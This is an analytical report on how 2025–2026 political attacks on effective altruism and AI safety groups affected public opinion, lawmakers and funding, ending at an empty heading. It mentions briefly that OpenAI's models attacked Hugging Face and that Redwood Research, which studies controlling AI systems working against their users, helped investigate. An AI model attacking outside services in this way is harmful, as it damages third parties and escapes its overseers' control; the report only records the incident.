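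Safety groups' political advertising can mislead in other ways. Transformer points out that Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech," though its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable technology companies.

So far, investigators have found more hidden payment and impersonation on the industry's side. Part of that difference may come from who has been looking, since much of the evidence comes from Model Republic, which is linked to a group that campaigns for AI safety. Three of the articles in Model Republic's own Urban Legend data took a cautious or pro-safety line on AI. Somebody probably paid influencers to promote those too, but nobody has said who it was.

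## Have the attacks changed what the public and policymakers believe?

The attacks could change what people think of effective altruism, how much they trust AI safety experts, or whether they believe AI is dangerous, and any of these can change without the others. Amy Kremer of Humans First, for example, says she joined because of stories about chatbots harming children, so persuading her that effective altruism is a cult would give her no reason to worry less about AI.

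Pollsters have asked Americans many times about the danger, occasionally about effective altruism, and hardly ever about AI safety experts.

### Few Americans had an opinion of effective altruism to change

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% of US adults would say they had heard of effective altruism. But 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term, so the researchers also asked people to explain what effective altruism meant. Judging by those explanations, only 1–2% of adults knew something about it, and fewer than 1% could clearly describe one of its core ideas.

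Even the collapse of FTX did not make effective altruism well known. In a survey of 6,130 people published in May 2022, six months before the collapse, 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, and 2.6% passed the strictest checks on that claim. In October 2023, after nearly a year of headlines about Sam Bankman-Fried, about 16% claimed to have heard of it, and between 1% and 3% passed, depending on how strict the check was. In another survey after the collapse, only 13 of the 233 people who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when explaining what it was or where they had heard of it.

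Among the few who knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 among those who hadn't, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.008). This is the most direct sign that the scandal hurt the movement's image, but it is weaker than the p-value suggests. Only about 1% of the 5,600 respondents, or 56 people, knew of the movement, so the comparison probably involves a few dozen people. They also weren't randomly assigned to hear about FTX, and people who follow financial news may have disliked effective altruism anyway.

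Rethink Priorities then read a short description of the movement to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. Democrats were more positive than Republicans (67% against 50%). The overall reaction was slightly less favorable than in the summer of 2024, and the drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. The drop came months before David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and about a year before Pete Hegseth's statement. If a new survey found a further drop among Republicans, the earlier trend could explain part of it.

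There is very little evidence from after September 2026. Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, wrote in October that a majority of people familiar with its tenets support it. He cited *The Economist* but gave no figure, and a majority of that group already approved in 2025. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that "people are curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October, eNCA reported. His evidence is anecdotal, he has a reason to sound optimistic, and people who travel to an effective altruist conference are not a representative sample of the public.

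Even a good new poll would be easy to misread, because the attacks may have changed who has heard of effective altruism. Suppose that 1.5% of adults knew of it beforehand and 67% of them approved, and that the Pentagon's posts introduced it to another 4.5%, of whom only 40% approved. Approval among those aware of it would fall from 67% to 47% without anyone having changed their mind. Yet the share of all adults who knew of it and approved would rise from 1% to 2.8%. This result would partly fit both possibilities that Nolan and Forlini raise, that branding effective altruism an enemy of America will neutralise it or that it will give the movement its biggest platform ever.

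### Do people trust those who warn about AI?

None of the main polls from the autumn of 2026 reported how much people trust independent AI safety researchers. Two included questions about the leaders of AI companies. Those leaders are the most visible people giving the warnings, but opinions of them are a poor guide to opinions of a nonprofit like METR.

In a mid-September *Politico* poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity really believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The charge of industry hype may have persuaded this sizeable minority, or they may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

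Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have both distrusted AI company leaders and shared the fear that leaders such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have talked about. An attack that further lowers trust in these leaders may do little to reduce that fear. It could even increase it, since people who think a company's leaders are dishonest have more reason to worry about what the company builds.

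Anthropic's reputation held up well after its first fight with the administration. In the Axios Harris reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies, published in May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios (2026). Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point in their view of Anthropic, less than three months after Hegseth's statement. For OpenAI, the gap had grown from one point in 2024 to 12, with Republicans viewing it more favorably. If Republicans had followed Hegseth's lead, Anthropic should have had the wider gap. But many may not have heard about the dispute, and the ranking came out four months before the September campaign.

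### What experiments on attacking scientists have found

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of an attack from the effect of everything else in the news, because researchers decide at random who reads the attack. No published experiment seems to have tested attacks on AI safety researchers, but psychologists and doctors have tested similar attacks in other fields.

Ralph Barnes and colleagues ran two such experiments, published in 2018, with 439 college students and 199 other adults. Participants read scientists' claims, each accompanied by an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both, and then rated their attitude to the claim. Some personal attacks lowered support for a claim about as much as criticism of its evidence did. An alleged conflict of interest lowered support roughly as much as an allegation of fraud, while complaints about a scientist's education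 or past sloppiness had much less effect.

Funding matters to expert readers too. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of each trial and the funding statement. When the summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a physician would be more willing to prescribe the drug were 0.52 times what they were when it named the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. At those odds, a 50% chance of being more willing would fall to about 34%. The odds with a drug company as funder were also 0.68 times what they were when the summary named no funder. The physicians marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones, so they were using the funding to discount evidence they could have judged directly.

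Accusations of hypocrisy can also work. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that when people were told that climate researchers used a lot of energy, they considered the researchers less credible and were less inclined to take their advice on saving energy. A researcher who warns about AI while working for a company that builds it is open to a similar accusation.

AI safety researchers seem to risk less damage to their credibility by asking for regulation than by having an undisclosed funder come to light. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a specific policy. The scientist's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

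These results make it plausible that the "billionaire front" charge works better than the "cult" charge, because a funding claim gives readers a specific reason to suspect bias. But the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. Participants were mostly judging strangers on subjects they had little other information about. By September 2026, Americans had heard warnings about AI from company heads, senators and an employee who had just resigned, so discrediting one of these people would still leave the others. Many Americans had also used AI themselves.

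An accusation's effect also depends on who makes it. The experiments presented accusations as plain information, but Americans heard many of them from an administration they already had opinions about. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. His attacks may persuade his supporters but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on everyone else. The experiments also measured attitudes minutes after a single reading, so nobody knows whether the effect would fade within a week or build up over a year of repetition.

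### How worried is the public about AI?

The most quoted figure from the period is that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. It comes from the *Politico* poll, which the London firm Public First (not the American campaign group Public First Action) ran online from 13 to 15 September among 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called that outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37%.

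Other pollsters asked different questions and got very different numbers. The Argument, a magazine that has received a grant from Coefficient Giving, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in early summer and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). YouGov asked about technology in general earlier in the year.

| Poll | Date (2026) | What people were asked about | Result |
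|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | By March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Human extinction because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| The Express Tribune, on the *Politico* poll | 13 to 15 September | Risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

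The last three rows measure different things, so the apparent surge in fear from top to bottom may not be real. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully call it a moderate risk, say they are very concerned, and deny that it is likely. Registered voters also differ from adults in general.

Polls that repeat a question are more useful, and they don't show a simple jump in September. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year, so the increase began well before the Pentagon mentioned effective altruism. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. That question isn't about extinction, but it was asked both before and after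 Jacob Coxon's resignation and the start of the administration's campaign.

How much people cared about AI did change. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, and only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, compared AI with abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

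Coxon's posts and the attack on Hugging Face came next. Blue Rose Research, the polling firm run by the Democratic strategist David Shor, found that the importance people place on AI rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. Most readers learned of the finding second-hand, through Johnston's citation of a post by Shor, and the size of the rise is hard to judge without the wording of the question.

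Blue Rose also has a political purpose. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) called one of the firm's earlier reports on AI a Democratic messaging document, because the last slide identified the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank with its own interests, since its funders include technology companies. Its complaint is a good reason to be wary of Blue Rose's tests of campaign messages, but a weaker reason to reject a comparison between two of Blue Rose's own readings. Blue Rose had already reported in the spring that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. That is hard to reconcile with The Argument's 6%, unless very few voters chose those issues either or the two questions were quite different.

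On policy, the public was closer to the AI safety community than to the president. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted development slowed rather than stopped. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

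Respondents agree more about what to do than about why. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

### Why rising concern doesn't mean the attacks failed

The 63% in the *Politico* poll can't show that anti-AI sentiment has grown since the administration began its campaign, although Nolan and Forlini cited it on 23 September when they wrote that such sentiment seemed to have grown. The poll started on the day Trump called people who want to slow AI a negative force and finished the day after the "hoax" posts, so most respondents would have had little time to hear about the campaign, let alone be persuaded by it. Showing growth would also require an earlier result for the same question.

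Even if concern did rise, the attacks may have kept it from rising further. The attacks came in response to the same events that frightened people, so a rise is expected whether or not the attacks worked. If the share of worried Americans would have gone from 50% to 70% without the attacks but reached only 63% with them, the attacks reduced concern by seven percentage points even though it grew overall. Or the attacks may have increased concern, since a president who writes six posts about AI in a day draws attention to it.

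If the attacks persuaded Trump's supporters, their concern should have fallen relative to that of his opponents. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 10 points. An earlier YouGov question about technology showed a nine-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. The questions and groups differ too much for a precise comparison, but nothing in these polls suggests that Republicans had suddenly stopped worrying by mid-September. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted to pause AI development, while only 31% of all respondents wanted to continue it. To find out whether the campaign worked later, a pollster would have to ask both groups the same questions again.

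The attackers may also not need to change public opinion. If the aim is to stop a law, it is enough to make a few legislators reluctant to be seen with the law's supporters.

### What lawmakers and officials have done

Nobody seems to have surveyed lawmakers on effective altruism or counted how often they mention it in hearings, so the evidence below is a handful of cases.

The charge has reached Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz made a version of it in his 2024 letter about RAND. But Cruz already opposed AI regulation, so the letter is not evidence that the charge persuaded him.

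Appointments are a slightly better test, because the decisions can be observed. The best-known dispute, over Paul Christiano's job at the US AI Safety Institute, ended with his appointment. No official is known to have admitted rejecting someone for ties to effective altruism, but such cases could easily stay hidden, since people who never get an interview rarely learn why.

Bills have also become law despite attacks on their supporters. In September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same author and again had Encode's support. The main difference was that SB 53 demanded much less of the companies. New York's RAISE Act also became law, though in a weaker form. In both states the industry seems to have gained more by arguing over the bills' text than by attacking the people behind them.

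In Washington, Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill came just after the news about Hugging Face, which suggests that he was responding to incidents rather than to anyone's reputation. In mid-September, at the height of the administration's campaign, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said the country needed to "pump the brakes" and called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

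Lieu and Van Hollen are Democrats, however, as are Newsom and the legislators who wrote both state laws. They had little reason to heed the Pentagon's opinion of effective altruism, and some may have gained from defying it. The attacks were most likely to sway Republican legislators, but there is much less evidence about them. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, backed Trump's "hoax" posts, but a speaker usually backs a president of the same party. Better evidence would be whether Republicans who had been willing to sponsor AI safety bills, or to meet the groups behind them, stopped doing so after September.

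White House officials advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei, whom one of them considered too weird. This is the clearest sign that someone's image affected a decision, but it is one anonymous remark about one man, and the advice came months before the September campaign. It also didn't exclude the company permanently, because Anthropic later joined the administration's voluntary safety plan.

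## How have scandal and attack affected funding?

A handful of people supply most of the money for AI safety, so the attacks could do serious damage by frightening these donors, even if most voters and legislators were unmoved. Funding dropped suddenly once, in November 2022, because of a fraud rather than an attack. Since 2024 it has grown very quickly, including in the months after officials in Washington joined the attacks.

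### What FTX promised, and what its creditors took back

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the fund had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments by June, and by 1 September its awards had reached $160 million. That is a pace of nearly $300 million a year, though some grants were meant to last several years and others had nothing to do with AI, including one of the largest, $10 million for a vaccine start-up.

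The fund's staff resigned on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and said the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. It is still unclear how much of the money had reached grantees by then. Many grants came in instalments, and one outsider guessed that nearly half of what the fund had promised never arrived.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, even if they had spent it honestly. US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company reclaim some of its earlier payments and share them among its creditors. Claims can cover payments made shortly before the bankruptcy, or transfers made up to two years before it that put assets beyond creditors' reach. The Future Fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two years.

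Effective Ventures agreed to pay $26.8 million, equal to everything its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. Other donors agreed to cover any part of this that the charities no longer had. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another nonprofit and had already given it to the charities it supported. The FTX estate asked GiveWell and the other nonprofit to repay half each, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024 from its unrestricted funds, so that the charities it had supported would not have to repay anything.

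Lightcone says it had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it before FTX failed. It offered a large share of its remaining assets to settle the FTX estate's claim, but the estate refused and sued.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replaced some of the lost money. It gave $753,162 to individual Future Fund grantees who needed time to find other work, and made separate grants to organisations that had lost funding.

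### Yearly grants since the collapse

Funding was flat or slightly down in the first two years after FTX collapsed. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) originally found a steady decline in effective altruist grants from 2022, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed out missing grants. One reader calculated from the original data that grants for long-term and existential risks fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The databases behind that figure don't include FTX's own grants, so the fall was larger for people who had depended on FTX.

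Growth then came mainly from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and setting up organisations. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The figures for technical research come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The figures for all causes come from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo by a manager at Giving What We Can, who collected them from more than 70 organisations.

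| Money committed or moved | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | Not published |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | About $650 million | About $1 billion | Not published |
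| All effective giving organisations, all causes | About $1.2 billion | About $2 billion | Not published |

The 2026 total overstates how much grantees can spend this year, because Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, will pay to set up a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Spreading those sums over several years would still leave a large increase.

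In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave about as much to global health as to AI safety, though its AI safety funding has since grown much faster. Its grants that year totaled over $1 billion, and Moore estimates that about 35% of that, or roughly $350 million, went to global health. Jacob Davis of Jacobin put the total at about $840 million, with only $150 million for global health and development. Those figures are probably lower because Coefficient Giving's public database omits some grants and adds others late.

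#### Is the $1.25 billion figure right?

William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in Compact that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism "deployed $1.25 billion" in 2025. He gives no source and doesn't name the six.

Thibeau's figure for the six organisations is about the right size but probably too low. By Moore's count, Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion and GiveWell about $490 million, which together exceed it. The figure would fit better if the six left out GiveWell. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, moved about $180 million, and the next few organisations about $30 million each. Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge and four of these smaller organisations together moved about $1.3 billion.

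Thibeau uses the $1.25 billion figure to argue that Congress should treat the "philanthropic apparatus of frontier AI" as unaccountable power. But Moore estimates that about half of effective giving in 2025 went to global health and about 30% to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Anyone who quotes $1.25 billion as the budget of a campaign about AI is therefore including a large amount of global health spending.

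### Why Good Ventures left some causes in 2024

Scandal can reduce funding even when a donor still believes in the work, because defending a controversial grant takes time and attention that the donor would rather spend elsewhere. The best-documented case is Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money.

In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced that the foundation would leave a handful of areas and enter no new ones for the time being. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Total giving was about $650 million a year, so they received less than about $33 million. Berger did not list the areas, but people in the field identified work on wild animals, insects and shrimp, whether AI systems could be conscious, and building the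 rationalist community.

Moskovitz answered questions in public for days. He said that research on AI consciousness could encourage people to think that AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". Many readers concluded that he was worried about publicity, but he objected that this explanation was too narrow. He said that his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer than his money, so he was dropping work where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. For example, he still thought insect welfare might be worth funding, but nobody had convinced him that it was a better use of money than helping chickens or pigs.

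He was harsher about the rationalists. He thought their habit of judging ideas without regard to who holds them, or what else those people believe, made room for offensive views even at other people's events. He wrote that he couldn't control what norms the community chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it". The Manifest conference, whose guest list seemed to confirm his view, took place within days of the announcement, but it can't have been the main cause because Berger had already told the affected grantees by then.

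One reader pointed out that most hostile coverage of effective altruism had been about FTX, billionaires and extinction from AI, and that Good Ventures was still funding AI work. The reader argued that if Good Ventures wanted to avoid bad press, it had cut the wrong things. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, meaning that making fewer controversial grants attracts less hostility, whatever the topic. Still, the objection supports his claim that publicity was only part of the reason for the cuts.

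The collapse of FTX affected the decision indirectly. While Bankman-Fried was giving, Moskovitz felt that other large donors were arriving and would share the responsibility. After the collapse, he was again the main donor to most of these causes and had to answer for almost every unusual project in them. He told critics that he wanted others to fund the work he was leaving.

#### Lightcone's losses

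Open Philanthropy's last grants to Lightcone, made in 2023, totaled $2.96 million over two years. They included a $370,000 "exit grant" for projects other than LessWrong, so the funder was already withdrawing from part of Lightcone's work a year before the announcement.

Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund it, and that the ban also covered organisations that did "almost any amount" of rationalist community-building. Lightcone said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Lightcone has a stake in this account because it lost the money, but Moskovitz's public comments support the main point. He said that he didn't trust his grantmakers' judgement enough to leave such cases to them.

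With FTX gone as well, Lightcone had lost two of its three largest funders. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money. Small donors have covered part of the gap. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised by June of a $2 million goal, though Lightcone may have received other gifts through other channels.

Pollock guesses that the loss of Good Ventures' money resulted from the FTX scandal. That is partly right, since Moskovitz spoke of being left as the only large donor, but his complaint about the rationalists' tolerance of offensive views was unrelated to the fraud.

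### One large funder, and Anthropic's shares

A rough calculation from Moore's estimates suggests that the field depends on Coefficient Giving for about five-sixths of its funding. All these organisations together moved $2 billion in 2025, of which about 30%, or $600 million, went to catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving moved $1 billion of that total, and about half of it, or $500 million, went to the same causes.

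Good Ventures provided roughly four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's money that year. If Coefficient Giving spread its other donors' money evenly across causes, the couple behind Good Ventures paid for about two-thirds of the total. Some funders didn't report their figures to Moore, so the real share is probably a bit lower. All other funders combined gave roughly $100 million to catastrophic risks in each of 2024 and 2025, so the field became more dependent on Coefficient Giving as it grew.

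Berger called this kind of reliance a structural risk in 2024. Coefficient Giving has since found more donors, and in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, to over $200 million. But Anthropic is now the main hope for changing the balance of funding.

#### Where the listing stands

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. As of early December, most of the charitable money is still tied up in shares.

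It comes from three sources:

- Anthropic put 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its own Public Benefit Fund. It has not said when the fund will start paying out.
- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion. The company matches these gifts, at up to three shares for every one, which would add about $53 billion.
- The seven founders have promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

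The first two are together worth about $144 billion at the 23 November price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The company's filing also describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable". *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued those promises in October at the last private share price, so their value on paper rose by about $32 billion in a month.

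Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Moore expects many of these donors to be sympathetic, since some were involved in effective giving long before they had money. Dario Amodei, for instance, took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student. Anthropic's own announced gifts have been more conventional, including $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that, according to the treasury secretary, at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children.

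Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its grantees now, partly so that they will be ready for new donors. This is sensible if the donors appear, because hiring takes time. But it recreates a danger from 2022, when charities made plans around a fortune held in one volatile asset. Anthropic has real revenue, and nothing suggests fraud, but a crash in its share price would still force a charity that had doubled its staff to lay people off.

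#### Why critics see a conflict of interest

Torres expects the listing to bring effective altruism "billions and billions of dollars" and thinks people should worry about it. Torres objects partly to waste, citing the $18.5 million that Effective Ventures spent on a mansion in Oxfordshire. Most effective altruists learned about the purchase only after Torres criticised it on Twitter.

The more serious complaint concerns independence. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

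At the current size of the pledges, each $1 fall in Anthropic's share price reduces their $144 billion value by about $1.6 billion. If a safety group showed that a new Claude model was much more dangerous than the company had admitted, and the shares fell by 10%, the group would have helped to remove more than $14 billion from the pool that it and its colleagues hope to draw on. Researchers can notice this without anyone threatening them.

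Defenders can point to Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds and which OpenAI brought in to help investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so this is weak evidence that donors with Anthropic shares would pay for an equally hostile investigation of Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna's decision to move their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit is also only a partial answer. It stops them from profiting personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when the shares go up.

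The conflict would shrink if donors sold their shares soon after the restrictions end and gave the cash to funds they don't control. Some may instead put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Anthropic also spends on politics directly, and gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, double the amount known in the summer. Critics who already see the safety movement as the company's lobby are unlikely to treat its staff's donations as separate.

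### Which cause did the most damage?

Fraud reduced funding the most, by a wide margin. FTX's collapse removed a funder that was awarding money at a rate of nearly $300 million a year, while Good Ventures' exits in 2024 cost at most about a ninth of that. Honest recipients of FTX money are also known to have repaid more than $27 million. For a particular organisation, though, Good Ventures' exits could have mattered more. Lightcone, for example, could have survived the loss of FTX much more easily if Good Ventures had stayed.

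Ordinary changes of priority explain most changes in funding since then, and they have mostly helped AI safety. Berger wrote in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. It then roughly tripled, which Coefficient Giving attributes to faster AI progress and the prospect of new donors. Other causes have done less well. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* observed that ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, had made deep cuts while money for AI grew. There is no sign that a scandal caused those cuts.

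Political pressure is the hardest to measure. In 2024, Moskovitz described anxiety about possible retribution for his political work, but he gave it as an example of a burden he was willing to bear. Coefficient Giving has since expanded its policy work and hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy team in Washington, which suggests that it has not been intimidated. It also says that the main limit on its giving is staff time. Smaller groups may be more exposed, as The Midas Project found when it tried to buy insurance.

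No major funder has publicly said that it withdrew because of the attacks of 2025 and 2026. But some may have done so without giving their reasons, and the best funding figures stop at August, just before the administration's harshest month.

There is also no publicly known US government inquiry into Coefficient Giving or the other main funders, though an inquiry can stay confidential for a long time. Thibeau's article only urges Congress to demand disclosure. Senator Ted Cruz criticised Open Philanthropy in a 2024 letter, but the letter was about RAND. The British inquiry into Effective Ventures was about FTX and began years before the current attacks.

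The attacks may most affect people who have not yet donated. Next spring, thousands of Anthropic employees will be able to choose where to donate their shares. Some of them will have seen the Pentagon call effective altruism un-American, and a gift to a food bank is much easier to explain than one to a group associated with the movement.

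## How have the people attacked responded?

Since 2022, individuals and organisations in AI safety have variously tried to avoid the association with effective altruism, explain it or defend it. Anthropic employees who worry about how a gift to an AI safety group will look face the same choice. Some people in the field have also tried to fix what critics complained about, or to find allies whom nobody could call effective altruists.

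### The people who are only "adjacent"

After FTX collapsed, many people who had called themselves effective altruists began to say they were "EA adjacent". *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the change to shock. It argues that people who had built their lives around the movement greatly overestimated how much outsiders blamed them for the fraud. Surveys taken after the collapse support this, since few people who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX.

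Readers of the post offered other explanations. One had dropped the label after raising concerns about Scott Alexander's views with staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism and getting what seemed a very weak answer. Another thought effective altruists want to look objective, since people discount predictions from anyone who has taken a side, as they would a declared Yankees fan's prediction about the World Series. A third admitted to mixed motives, including status and job prospects, and suspected that people tell themselves a more flattering story. One reader said many people in Britain avoided the label even before 2020, so FTX can't fully explain why people avoid it.

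For some people, "adjacent" is an accurate description of their relationship to effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes people who feel that the movement pointed them to the right problem and has nothing more to offer them. One PauseAI supporter identifies less with effective altruism now, partly because it seems too close to the AI industry, but still openly explains the connection and endorses the principles when asked.

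Anthropic's leaders have been less forthcoming. In her *Wired* interview, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", that she didn't identify with the term, and that it seemed a bit outdated. Effective altruists quickly pointed out that her husband had co-founded the movement's largest funder, and that the couple's 2017 wedding page said they were excited about effective altruism. Her remarks made it look as if she had reason to conceal ties that had never been secret. In a later interview, she compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. This is a better answer because the old ties don't contradict it.

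There is a good argument for keeping a distance from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried talked about it constantly, which helped FTX's image, and the movement's reputation suffered when he turned out to be a fraud. If Anthropic does something terrible, the damage to effective altruism will be smaller because the company never claimed to represent it. But whenever a respected member drops the label, the people who keep it become a little easier to caricature, and the organisations that trained and funded that member get no credit.

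Distancing oneself from effective altruism hasn't satisfied the critics either. Torres calls Anthropic an effective altruist organisation, whatever its founders say. In Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, William Thibeau writes that scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name, "but the ideas endure".

Dario Amodei also tried reassurance in October 2025, after Sacks accused Anthropic of making "woke AI". He published a long statement saying that the company's models were not politically biased and that it was committed to American leadership in AI, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Four months later, Hegseth still accused the company of effective altruist rhetoric. That dispute was about a contract, so a more candid answer about effective altruism probably wouldn't have prevented it.

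### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the same month that Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons for the change. The organisation had begun as outsourced staff for Good Ventures but increasingly worked with other donors, and people often confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" also suggested more transparency than it still practised. In its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and written about the possible drawbacks of new employees.

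The announcement doesn't mention effective altruism's reputation. Sacks's phrase can't have prompted the change, because the communications director began reviewing the name in 2024 and the leadership debated it in February 2025. FTX and Politico's reporting came earlier and could have played a part, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. The stated reason about donors is consistent with the fact that other donors were giving much more by then.

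The name change still left room for criticism. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, points out that the announcement didn't mention Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024. The omission isn't evidence of anything improper, but the additional names make the organizations harder for a suspicious reader to follow.

Coefficient Giving's changes to its website matter more. It said each of its funds would show its own featured grants instead of sharing one central database, and would list the donors who agree to be named. This may help donors who care about a single cause. But a funder accused of hidden influence would do better to keep every grant in one searchable place, and critics will be most interested in the donors who stay anonymous.

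### Does openness help?

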